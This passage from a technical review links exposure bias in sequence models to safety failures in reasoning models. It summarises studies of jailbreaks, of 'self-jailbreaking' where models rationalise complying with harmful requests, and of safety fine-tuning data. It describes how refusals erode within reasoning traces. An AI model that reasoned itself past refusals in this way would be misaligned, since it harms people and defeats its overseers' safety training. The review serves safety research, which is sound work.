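$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_1} \| Q_{x_1}) + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{x_1}} \mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2 \mid x_1 = z} \| Q_{x_2 \mid x_1 = z}) + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_{x_1}} \mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2} \| Q_{x_2 \mid x_1 = z}).$$

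The first two terms are ordinary training. In the third, the model is given its own first symbol $z$, but the target comes from an example whose first symbol it was not given. Its best prediction is then how often each symbol occurs in second place, regardless of the first. As $\epsilon$ falls to zero, the optimal model therefore treats the two symbols as independent.

If half the sequences in the data are AB and half are BA, the optimal model at $\epsilon = 0$ picks the second symbol at random, so half its output is AA or BB, which never occur in the data. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, a quarter of the optimal model's output is still AA or BB. DAgger avoids this because it asks an expert what should follow the sampled A, and the expert would answer B.

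Scheduled sampling nevertheless helped to win an image-captioning contest in 2015. Huszár speculated that training had stopped before the model reached the bad optimum. He also gave a different explanation for the odd text that language models produced. Ordinary training penalizes a model severely for missing something that occurs in the data, but only mildly for producing things that don't. A model too simple to fit the data will therefore spread its probability too widely, even if it is only given correct prefixes.

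### Translation outside the training domain

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) looked for harm from exposure bias when the input differs from the training data. They trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. After conventional training, they trained some of the models further with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model samples four candidate translations, a program scores their overlap with a reference translation, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

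Minimum Risk Training barely changed the overlap score (BLEU, from 0 to 100) on medical text, which went from 58.9 to 58.8. In the other domains it raised the score from 11.2 to 12.0. Native German speakers also counted hallucinations, which are translations that read at least partly fluently but have nothing to do with the source. For example, one conventionally trained model translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning in medicine leaflets. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of the conventional models' output on medical text and 33–35% in the other domains. Minimum Risk Training cut the share outside medical text from 35% to 29% in one configuration and from 33% to 26% in another.

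As with MIXER, the improvement could come from the new prefixes or from the new training signal. In a second, more specific test, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The conventional model preferred the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave the next word of either sentence about the same probability, so once it had started on the wrong sentence, little would have stopped it from continuing. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap at later positions. On medical text the later positions looked similar, but the model favoured the correct opening much more strongly and so rarely started on a wrong sentence.

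### Whether errors accumulate or fade

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested directly whether a model writes better after a real prefix than after its own, as it should if its own prefixes harm its output. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it prefixes of 20 to 60 words from real articles or from its own output, and scored the next 20 words. Real prefixes improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the gain did not grow with prefix length. Crowdworkers' ratings showed a similar gap, about 1% in quality and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted the text before it.

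They also deliberately damaged real prefixes by shuffling their words, which lowered the BLEU score by 6% at 20 words and 10% at 60. But when the model first wrote a stretch of its own text after the shuffled prefix, the later text was closer to normal. They called this self-recovery and titled the published version *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021).

They acknowledge that a model that ignores its prefix altogether would pass their test, so a low exposure-bias score does not guarantee good text. Huszár says scheduled sampling pushes models towards this behaviour.

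Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite verdict by adding up errors over a whole text. They let the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. The loss at each step was the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. With $R_{\le l}$ for the total loss on the model's own text up to length $l$, and $e_{\le l}$ for the average loss per step on real text, they define the excess error as

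$$\frac{R_{\le l} - l\, e_{\le l}}{l\, e_{\le l}}.$$

The excess is zero if errors do not accumulate. It was 61% when the model always chose the most probable token and 39% under ordinary random sampling. It also grew almost in proportion to length, so the total loss grew faster than linearly. Arora and colleagues call this growth near-quadratic and say it confirms the theory. But errors compounded far more slowly than in the theory's worst case, which would multiply the loss of a 512-token text by 512. The measured factor was about 1.4 to 1.7.

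The expert is also a language model and may predict poorly after the repetitive text that GPT-2 often produced, so some of the measured excess could be the expert's error.

Several differences in design help to explain the disagreement. He and colleagues measured quality at one point in the text, whereas Arora and colleagues measured a running total over texts several times as long. If the 39% excess grew linearly, it would be only about 5% after 60 tokens. That is still more than He and colleagues found, and they saw no upward trend, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The method of choosing tokens also matters, because random sampling, which He and colleagues used, mostly produces typical text, while always taking the most probable token led GPT-2 into loops. He and colleagues also used a model trained on the kind of article it was writing, whereas Arora and colleagues used GPT-2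 without such training. Wang and Sennrich's results are consistent with this last difference, since the failures they counted were rare in the training domain and common outside it.

Arora and colleagues found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on real prefixes (0.9997) but only weakly with the loss per step on the model's own text (0.40). Similarly, a low loss on safety demonstrations doesn't show that a model will do well when continuing its own text.

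These studies are now history. Their models were tiny by current standards, and none had learned to check its own working.

### Reasoning distillation

Current reasoning models write much longer texts, and smaller ones often learn from a larger model's traces. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that distillation suffers from two opposite biases. A student that learns only from the teacher's traces makes errors that cascade when it reasons alone. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch between training and use by training the student on its own reasoning, but the teacher must then predict the next token after flawed reasoning that it would not have written. They call this "reversed exposure bias".

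Their direct measurements are weak evidence for either bias. The student's next-token predictions after its own text and after the teacher's text differ more as the texts get longer, and so do the teacher's. But two solutions to the same problem also become less alike as they get longer, and even a flawless model would predict different words after different texts. The teacher also assigns lower probability than the student does to the tokens the student wrote, but this is true on average whenever one model scores text sampled from another, however good the scoring model is.

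The training results are more informative. Their method, MOTAB, works in four steps:

1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each step.
2. If the probability falls below a threshold, the algorithm goes back to the step where it dropped most sharply. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain.
3. The teacher continues from just before that step.
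4. The training text joins the student's flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction.

The student thus practises turning back after its own mistake, while the teacher writes its correction without having the mistake in view.

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, MOTAB averaged 66.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% for SFT on the teacher's traces and 59.4% for the best version of speculative distillation, in which the teacher immediately replaces unlikely steps. The full method also did best in the ablations, but those results are less certain. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the student succeeded in 34.2% of attempts with the full method, 30.8% without going back, and 32.1% when the training text left out the flawed attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the differences are eight and five correct attempts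 out of 240.

On-policy distillation did about as well as MOTAB in a comparison with smaller models, which suggests that reversed exposure bias was not severe in this comparison. On AIME 2024, a version of on-policy distillation succeeded on 32.9% of attempts, MOTAB on 33.8%, and SFT on 18.8%. On the MATH benchmark, on-policy distillation was ahead of MOTAB by 0.2 points. Both methods expose the student to its own text, and in these tests that mattered far more than limiting the teacher's exposure to it.

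A teacher can also have too much information. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, studied self-distillation in which the teacher copy is given a worked solution. They always showed it the final answer and varied the share of the solution it saw from none to all. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, half was the best fixed share. The mismatch between student and teacher grew as the share rose, and on hard problems the lowest share worked best. Adjusting the share during training raised accuracy by one to just over two points compared with always showing the full solution.

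### Handing a task to an expert part-way

Exposure bias is a harder problem for software agents because their mistakes change the files they work on as well as the text they read. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix bugs over up to 80 turns. They measured how far a student model's runs drift from its expert's by turning each run's history into a vector and comparing the two sets of vectors. The distance rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and then more slowly, even though the student had trained on the expert's runs. As a control, they compared random subsets of the expert's own runs, which stayed close together. The distillation study's measurements lack this control.

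Lauffer and colleagues produce on-policy expert corrections by having the student start a task and an expert take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. They keep only runs that pass the software's tests, remove those with long repetitive loops, and train the student on the expert's turns alone. DAgger would ask the expert for one action in each of the student's states, so there would be no run finished by the expert to test. Letting the expert finish makes this testing possible but loses DAgger's guarantee, because after the handover the states increasingly result from the expert's actions rather than the student's.

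The table shows the share of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified that a 32-billion-parameter student fixed. The student's expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training of the student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
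| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The student trained on the even mixture solved 23 more problems than the one trained on 2,000 full expert runs, with datasets of nearly equal size. Training on the student's turns as well removed almost all of this gain, and training only on the student's own successful runs made this model much worse. It benefited from learning in states it had reached itself, but imitating its own actions there hurt it. For a 7-billion-parameter student, including its turns made no difference.

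Later handovers seemed to help slightly more. The student solved 31.0% of problems after training on handovers in turns 0–6 and 32.6% after training on those in turns 16–30, a difference of eight problems. Looping fell only slightly. GPT-5 judged that the original student was stuck in a loop in 58% of the cases where it submitted no solution, and the best mixture lowered this to 54%.

### From average quality to single failures

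Most of these experiments measure averages, which barely change when a long article contains a wrong word. For safety, a single unsafe answer matters even if the average hardly moves. Suppose a model's own prefixes ruin one response in a hundred and leave the others unaffected. Average quality then falls by about 1%. An effect of this size led He and colleagues to suggest that exposure bias may be overestimated. But if the ruined response explains how to make a weapon, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting that explanation at least once.

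Self-recovery may not carry over to unsafe reasoning either. The model in He et al. recovered from shuffled words by returning to ordinary prose, and raters gave higher marks to text that fitted its prefix. An unsafe plan is already ordinary prose, and the text that fits it best is the plan's next step. To recover, the model would have to depart from the plan in its prefix, and nothing in the Wikipedia experiments rewarded that.

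The translation result transfers more readily to safety, because Wang and Sennrich's models showed almost no weakness until the input changed, and an attacker chooses inputs unlike those in training. A model could score well on familiar harmful requests and still have the same fault. The agent experiments suggest that training on unsafe traces should keep the model's unsafe text in the prefix but out of the targets. Correction may be easier in safety than in software, since the expert can often stop and refuse instead of repairing anything.

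## Observations of where safety fails in long reasoning traces

Before reasoning models became common, researchers had found that the safety training of chat models could fail a few tokens into an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions and found that, on harmful requests, the two differed mainly in the probabilities of the first few answer tokens. Starting a pretrained model's answer with a stock refusal phrase made the model much safer, while safety-trained models often complied if the first few words of the answer were compliant.

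"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for alignment that mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. In most safety data, the answer to a harmful request refuses from its first word, so the model is never trained to refuse after a harmful opening. This is exposure bias over a very short span of tokens. Adding fixed training examples that begin harmfully and then refuse made the models more resistant to attacks, so covering unsafe states helped even without on-policy training.

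A reasoning model that tends to refuse in the first words of its answer may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it reaches that point. If it then answers unsafely, the cause could be that safety training didn't cover states deep in the trace, as the exposure-bias thesis claims, or that training for reasoning weakened refusal in general, including right after the prompt. Under the first explanation, the model would be safe early in a trace and less safe later, while under the second it would be less safe than before at every depth. Most observations of trained models fit both explanations because they record only what happens after a full trace.

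### Harm before and after reasoning training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) tested 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. The share was 60.4% for s1.1-32B, 50.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 29.5% for LIMO-32B, three reasoning models that the paper describes as built on Qwen-32B-Instruct. Among these three, the models that were more accurate on hard science questions also gave more harmful answers, but they differ in training data, so a comparison of three models can't show that better reasoning causes more harm.

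The DeepSeek figure may not be a true before-and-after comparison. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists that model's starting point as Qwen2.5-32B, which lacks the instruction training that the chat model received. The rise of almost 44 points for s1.1-32B is hard to dismiss, and it shows that reasoning training weakened refusal in ordinary use, but it doesn't show where in the trace the failure begins. The chat model also wrote no long traces, so the two models differ in both their weights and the states from which they answer.

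Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, narrowed down which part of the training makes models less safe. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems, using only correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. One version of the data included the full reasoning trace, while the other kept only the step-by-step summary and answer that followed it. The attack success rate on harmful requests rose substantially in all three models after training with traces, and much less after training without them. Both versions had the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics itself can't explain the difference.

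Ren and colleagues also searched the responses for self-rationalisation, in which a model supplies its own excuse for complying, such as an educational purpose. Their rule-based detectors found it in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. During training with traces, its frequency closely tracked the attack success rate (a correlation of 0.979). In their view, a model trained on traces learns a general habit of persisting until a problem is solved, and then treats its own refusal as one more obstacle.

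The difference between 31.0% and 67.3% could come from length alone. On ordinary instructions, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 3,300 tokens per response after training with traces and about 650 after training without them. If every 650-token stretch had an independent 31% chance of containing a match, a response five times as long would contain one 84% of the time. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data points are successive stages of training, during which many things change together. Neither objection affects the rise in the attack success rate, which was measured by having GPT-4.1 judge the responses, not by counting phrases.

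This experiment can't test the claim that safety training misses late states, because the models had received no safety training. Whatever tendency to refuse they had came from pretraining. The two versions of the data also differ in how much text the model learns from, and only one trains the model to write a trace, which can go wrong. Making the trace-trained model answer without a trace would help separate these effects.

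### Removing and lengthening the trace

Jiang and colleagues ran such a test on six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In one condition they inserted an empty trace, so the model had to answer at once. In another they inserted a single sentence saying that the request needed little thought. In the third they lengthened the model's own trace by blocking its end marker, optionally adding a word such as "Wait" each time. They stopped after blocking the marker ten times or when the trace reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for two of the models.

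| Model and test | Normal trace | Empty trace | One-sentence trace | Lengthened trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, StrongReject | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| 70B, StrongReject | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |
| 70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |

The results with an empty trace show that reasoning training had not removed these models' ability to refuse. With the same weights and the same prompt, the 7B model's share of safe answers rose from 36.4% to 99.7% when its trace was left empty. This supports the explanation that unsafe answers arise from states the model reaches while reasoning. It doesn't show that the failure happens late in the trace, because the model could already be likely to comply after its first sentence.

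Lengthening the trace made all six models safer on both tests. This is hard to explain if errors only accumulate, because more reasoning could not help if an unsafe trace could never become safe again. On StrongReject, lengthening removed about 71% of the 70B model's unsafe answers but about 9% of the 7B model's, so the ability to recover may depend on model size. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra text gives the model room to reflect. But the researchers added the word "Wait", which is also a cue to reconsider, so they changed the content and authorship of the trace as well as its length.

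They also found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones. This is weak evidence about whether failures happen late, since a refusal needs fewer words than a set of instructions.

A separate analysis labelled each trace and each answer using Llama-Guard, which had agreed with human labels on 88% of responses in a trial. On StrongReject, 57.2% of the traces were unsafe, and 39% of those still led to a safe answer. On WildJailbreak, 44.6% were unsafe, and only 18% of those led to a safe answer. Models sometimes recover from unsafe reasoning, then, but less often when the prompt is a jailbreak. Safe traces rarely preceded unsafe answers (4% on StrongReject and 12% on WildJailbreak). These figures pool models of very different sizes, and because each trace has a single label, they can't show where a trace turned unsafe.

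### Sentences that argue for compliance

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) looked for the sentences with which a model talks itself into complying with a harmful request. A model self-jailbreaks when it reasons its way past its own refusal even though the user hasn't tried to trick it. For example, it may assume that the user is a security professional or is writing a story. They tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers 60–95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were trained from.

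GPT-5 found at least one self-jailbreaking sentence in the traces behind 20–60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The remaining unsafe answers need another explanation. On 250 traces that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 had a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 93.0%. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, the model also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked some of the models directly whether the StrongReject prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 95–99% of them as unsafe, so they still had the knowledge needed for a good refusal.

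This failure doesn't seem to require long traces or training on text the model didn't write. One of the nine models had learned mathematics purely by reinforcement learning, and so from its own outputs, yet it also self-jailbroke. On-policy training on mathematics therefore does not protect safety by itself. The researchers also fixed the traces at 500 tokens, so all of these failures happened early for a reasoning model.

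For s1.1-7B, the change was visible even before the trace began. Yong and Bach estimated how strongly the model leaned towards compliance from its activations, the numbers that it computes internally for each token. They used opposing system prompts to make the original chat model either help or refuse, and from the activations in the two cases they derived a direction $v_l$ for each layer $l$. The compliance score at a given token is then

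$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert},$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at that token and $V$ joins the directions of all layers into one vector. They built a second score, for perceived harmfulness, in a similar way. At the last token of the harmful prompt, the compliance score in the later layers was much higher for s1.1-7B than for the chat model it came from. No part of the trace existed at that point, so late states can't be the cause. This is the most direct evidence here that reasoning training weakened refusal from the start, though it comes from one model and an indirect measure.

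It is unclear how high compliance at the end of the prompt fits with the near-perfect safety of other models after an empty trace. Yong and Bach explain that safety by noting that a model without a trace has no opportunity to self-jailbreak. But if compliance is already high before the trace begins, removing the trace should not be enough to restore refusal. An empty trace may return the model to a state that resembles ordinary chat, where its original safety training still applies. The models also differ, and neither study measured both effects in the same model.

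To isolate the effect of single sentences, Yong and Bach stopped the model after each self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking, leaving the earlier text unchanged. In 102 hand-labelled cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. The content of a single sentence therefore affects these scores. But the comparison measured internal scores, not final answers, and a model that avoids one self-jailbreaking sentence may well write another in the next sentence.

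The model could also still refuse after a self-jailbreaking sentence. When the researchers added the perceived-harmfulness direction to its activations from that point on, it refused more often, and stronger additions produced more refusals.

Safety training with very few examples had a similar effect. Yong and Bach added 50 fixed examples of safety reasoning to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1-7B and trained the chat model again. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, although about 37% of its safe responses still had self-jailbreaking sentences in the trace. It had learned to refuse despite these sentences by training on text it had not written. Unless the 50 examples contained similar excuses, the safety training carried over to states that the data did not cover. The traces were 500 tokens long, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold after 5,000.

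### Short safety demonstrations that work

Huang and colleagues found that short safety demonstrations protected better than long ones, the opposite of what would be expected if unsafe answers came mainly from late reasoning states that training did not cover. They fine-tuned their three reasoning models on 1,000 examples of either long traces from SafeChain or harmful questions followed by a short, fixed trace and a refusal. The short examples reduced harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% in s1.1-32B, while the long ones reduced them only to 30.8%. The rates after training on short and long examples, respectively, were 6.3% and 42.1% in the DeepSeek model and 1.2% and 30.5% in LIMO-32B, where the long examples left the rate slightly higher than before safety training. However, the short examples did more damage to reasoning, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models also refused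 harmless requests.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) included such a test in a broader comparison, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. Their training sets combined 1,000 responses to harmful requests with 100 responses to harmless ones. They tested each model on 50 harmful questions, asked directly and through two kinds of automated jailbreak. The table shows the average attack success rate in per cent.

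| Safety training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces, default prompt | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces, improved prompt | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Short traces by GPT-4o | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Template traces by GPT-4o | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Empty trace and fixed refusal | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

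The short traces did about as well as the best long ones. The stronger of the two jailbreak methods succeeded 13.5% of the time with short traces and 13.0% with improved long traces, averaged over the four models. The models also refused similar shares of harmless requests, 6.9% and 7.5% on average. Each figure in the table comes from only 150 responses, so a single response accounts for the difference between 6.7% and 7.3%. The comparison doesn't completely isolate length, because different models wrote the short and long traces, but the student wrote neither set.

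The content of the long traces made a much larger difference. Under the default prompt, DeepSeek-R1 often rejected the harmful core of a request but wavered over its harmless-looking framing, such as whether to adopt a persona the jailbreak requested. Zhang, Loye and colleagues call this weak vacillation. Their guard model did not remove traces with this pattern, so their share of the data rose from 33% to 66% after filtering. In tests with 250 training examples each, removing all other risky patterns brought no improvement, while removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. The improved prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse immediately and not to consider other ways of fulfilling the request.

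Poor results from fixed long demonstrations may therefore have nothing to do with exposure bias. When on-policy training is compared with SFT on unedited traces, a gain that seems to come from having the student write the traces could also have come from better editing. The weak-vacillation result also does not show that unsafe prefixes are bad training material, because the wavering sentences were among the training targets, whereas the student's mistakes in the agent experiments were not.

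Short demonstrations may work because the decision to comply comes within the first few tokens, as Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest. Alternatively, they may teach the model to write a short trace whenever it recognises a harmful request, so that its traces in use match those in training and no longer reach the late states. In either case, late states would remain untrained, and a model could still reach them if a long, harmless task turned harmful halfway through. None of these tests created that situation, because every trace started directly after a harmful request.

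The empty-trace row suggests that coverage matters in some cases. The 7B model learned to refuse after an empty trace, but its attack success rate stayed at 63.3%. It still solved 90.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, down from 93.0%, so it had probably not stopped reasoning. If it also wrote traces for harmful requests, it was no longer refusing from an empty trace, the only condition in which it had learned to refuse. Qwen3-14B became almost completely safe with the same data, perhaps because Qwen3 models already have a mode that uses an empty trace. The 7B result is the best sign of a coverage gap in these studies, but the gap is between no trace and some trace, not between short and long traces.

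### A test with fixed prefixes

To separate late failure from weakened refusal, an experiment would have to measure safety as a function of depth while holding the author and content of the unsafe prefix fixed. One way is to take an unsafe passage $u_a$, written by author $a$, and place it after $d$ tokens of neutral reasoning $h_d$ about a harmful prompt $x$. The quantity of interest is

$$S(d, a) = P(\text{safe answer} \mid x, h_d, u_a).$$

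The experiment could proceed as follows.

1. The model under test writes an unsafe passage of, say, 100 tokens in response to a harmful prompt.
2. The researchers insert the same passage after 0, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens of neutral reasoning by the same model, such as restatements of the question.
3. The model continues from each of these prefixes, and a judge labels the final answers.
4. The researchers repeat this with many prompts, with the model as it was before reasoning training, and with copies that received short or long safety demonstrations.

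If reasoning training only weakened refusal, $S$ would be lower than before at every depth, including $d = 0$, and roughly constant across depths. If safety training failed to cover late states, $S$ would start high and fall once $d$ exceeded the length of the safety demonstrations, and longer demonstrations would delay the fall. Both could happen in the same model, in which case $S$ would start lower and also fall with depth. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 independent prompts at each depth.

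To test the effect of authorship separately, the researchers would keep the depth fixed and replace the passage with another model's version of the same plan in different words. Comparing $S$ for the two passages would show whether unsafe text is harder to recover from when the model wrote it itself. This would help decide whether training on unsafe prefixes from other models is a good substitute for training on the student's own.

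The neutral reasoning could itself cause failures, because a model may use the prompt less reliably after 8,000 tokens of filler and so do worse on any task. Testing the model on harmless questions with the same filler would reveal this. The filler should also be text to which the model assigns high probability, because otherwise the splice would create a state that never occurs in use.

None of the studies above comes close to this design. Yong and Bach held the preceding trace fixed but varied the content of the next sentence, and Jiang and colleagues varied length and content together. Some researchers have cut natural traces at different depths to measure recovery, but this is not enough either, because a longer unsafe prefix usually contains more of the harmful plan.

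## Comparisons of fixed demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Without a test that holds the prefix fixed, the main evidence about authorship comes from comparing models after different kinds of safety training. Some student models are trained on traces from a larger model, some on traces from an earlier copy of the student, and some on the student's current output. If exposure bias is a large part of the problem, safety should improve as the training text gets closer to that current output. It often does, but the comparisons also change other things, such as the instructions given to the model that wrote the traces, the filter, or the form of the training signal.

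### Traces from a larger model

SafeChain and STAR-1 are sets of safety traces for SFT, and both recur as baselines in this research. SafeChain has 40,000 examples with prompts from WildJailbreak. Its developers sampled five responses per prompt, kept the prompt only if a guard model labelled all five safe, and picked one of the five at random. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples. A large model generated the traces using safety policies as a guide, and a language model judge selected the best ones. Lee and colleagues report that SafeChain's traces came from the full 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 rather than the 70-billion-parameter model derived from it. Both models are far larger than the students in these studies.

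SafeChain's filter favours easy prompts. If the teacher answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt passes the filter with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 59% for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 3% for $\alpha = 0.5$. The filter therefore removes nearly all jailbreaks that succeed against the teacher half the time.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned the same models on both data sets and also used reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts. They measured safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers a reward model scores from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, where GPT-4o judges how often the model refuses harmful requests. They measured reasoning with GPQA-Diamond (science) and AIME 2024 (mathematics), both scored in per cent. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

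| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no safety training | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
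| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Training on STAR-1 made both models safer, while training on SafeChain left the first model's safety unchanged and made the second less safe. The student wrote neither data set, so that alone can't explain why SafeChain failed. Jia and colleagues suspect the cause is that SafeChain's data is lower in quality and less strictly filtered, which fits the earlier finding that wavering in DeepSeek-R1's traces makes them worse demonstrations. The training schedules also differed, with five passes over STAR-1 and one over SafeChain, because longer training on SafeChain hurt reasoning.

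A third model provides some evidence that the distance between the demonstrations and the student's own outputs also matters. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture and pretraining data, by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues note that STAR-1's traces come from DeepSeek-R1, the model from which the DeepSeek student had also learned to reason. They found that the DeepSeek student was better than Granite at predicting the least likely 60% of tokens in these traces. Granite had less room to improve because it started out safer, but it also ended below the DeepSeek model, so its higher starting score does not fully explain its smaller gain. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their familiarity with DeepSeek's style.

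### Traces from the student itself

In ThinkSafe, a frozen copy of the student answers SafeChain's prompts, with an instruction to refuse added only to the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the student on the responses that Llama-Guard accepts, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The argument for self-written text starts from the earlier KL lemma, which splits the distance between safe training text $r$ and the frozen student $p_{\text{ref}}$ into an unavoidable term, $-\log\alpha$, and an extra term, $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}_{\text{ref}})$. For every response that the guard accepts, $p_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\, p^{+}_{\text{ref}}$, so $\log(r/p_{\text{ref}})$ is the sum of $-\log\alpha$ and $\log(r/p^{+}_{\text{ref}})$, and averaging over $r$ gives the two terms. The extra term is zero when $r = p^{+}_{\text{ref}}$, so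 among all training texts that the guard would accept, the student's own accepted responses are the closest to what it already writes.

ThinkSafe uses exactly this target for harmless prompts but not for harmful ones, because the refusal instruction changes which safe responses are likely. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the extra term for an external teacher, averaged over harmless and harmful prompts, and let $H$ be the same quantity for the student under the refusal instruction. The average distance from the original student is then larger for the teacher's text than for ThinkSafe's by

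$$\mathcal{K}_T - \mathcal{K}_{\text{TS}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H).$$

$H$ depends on how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of acceptable responses. If it doubled all of them, $H$ would be zero. Suppose instead that 90% of the student's acceptable responses steer the user towards something harmless and 10% are flat refusals, and that the instruction reverses these shares without changing anything within each group. Then $H = 0.9\log 9 - 0.1\log 9 \approx 1.76$, well above the 0.69 that results from discarding half of all responses. The instruction can therefore make many more responses acceptable and still move the training text far from what the student would write. ThinkSafe does better than a teacher on this measure only if $H$ is small enough. Lee and colleagues state this as a condition but do not prove that it holds for their models.

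The analysis is about preserving the student's abilities, and self-written text has no special safety advantage in it. If the trained model is at a KL distance $\delta$ from its target distribution, the guard rejects at most a share $1 - e^{-\delta}$ of its responses, or 9.5% for $\delta = 0.1$. This bound holds for any target made of accepted responses, including a teacher's. The corresponding bound for harmless prompts is loose. Filtering can change the average score of the training text by at most the share of responses that the guard rejects, which is under 1% for Qwen3-8B, but imperfect fitting can add $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or 22 points for $\delta = 0.1$. The theory also covers only prompts like those in training, while the reasoning tests use mathematics and science problems.

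As a check, Lee and colleagues measured how well the frozen student predicted each data set. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's, equivalent to geometric mean token probabilities of about 65% and 14%. Perplexity also depends on how varied the text is, so the lower value is only a rough sign that ThinkSafe's traces are closer to the student's own distribution.

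The table shows the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, followed by average accuracy on four reasoning tests, both in per cent.

| Qwen3 model | No safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
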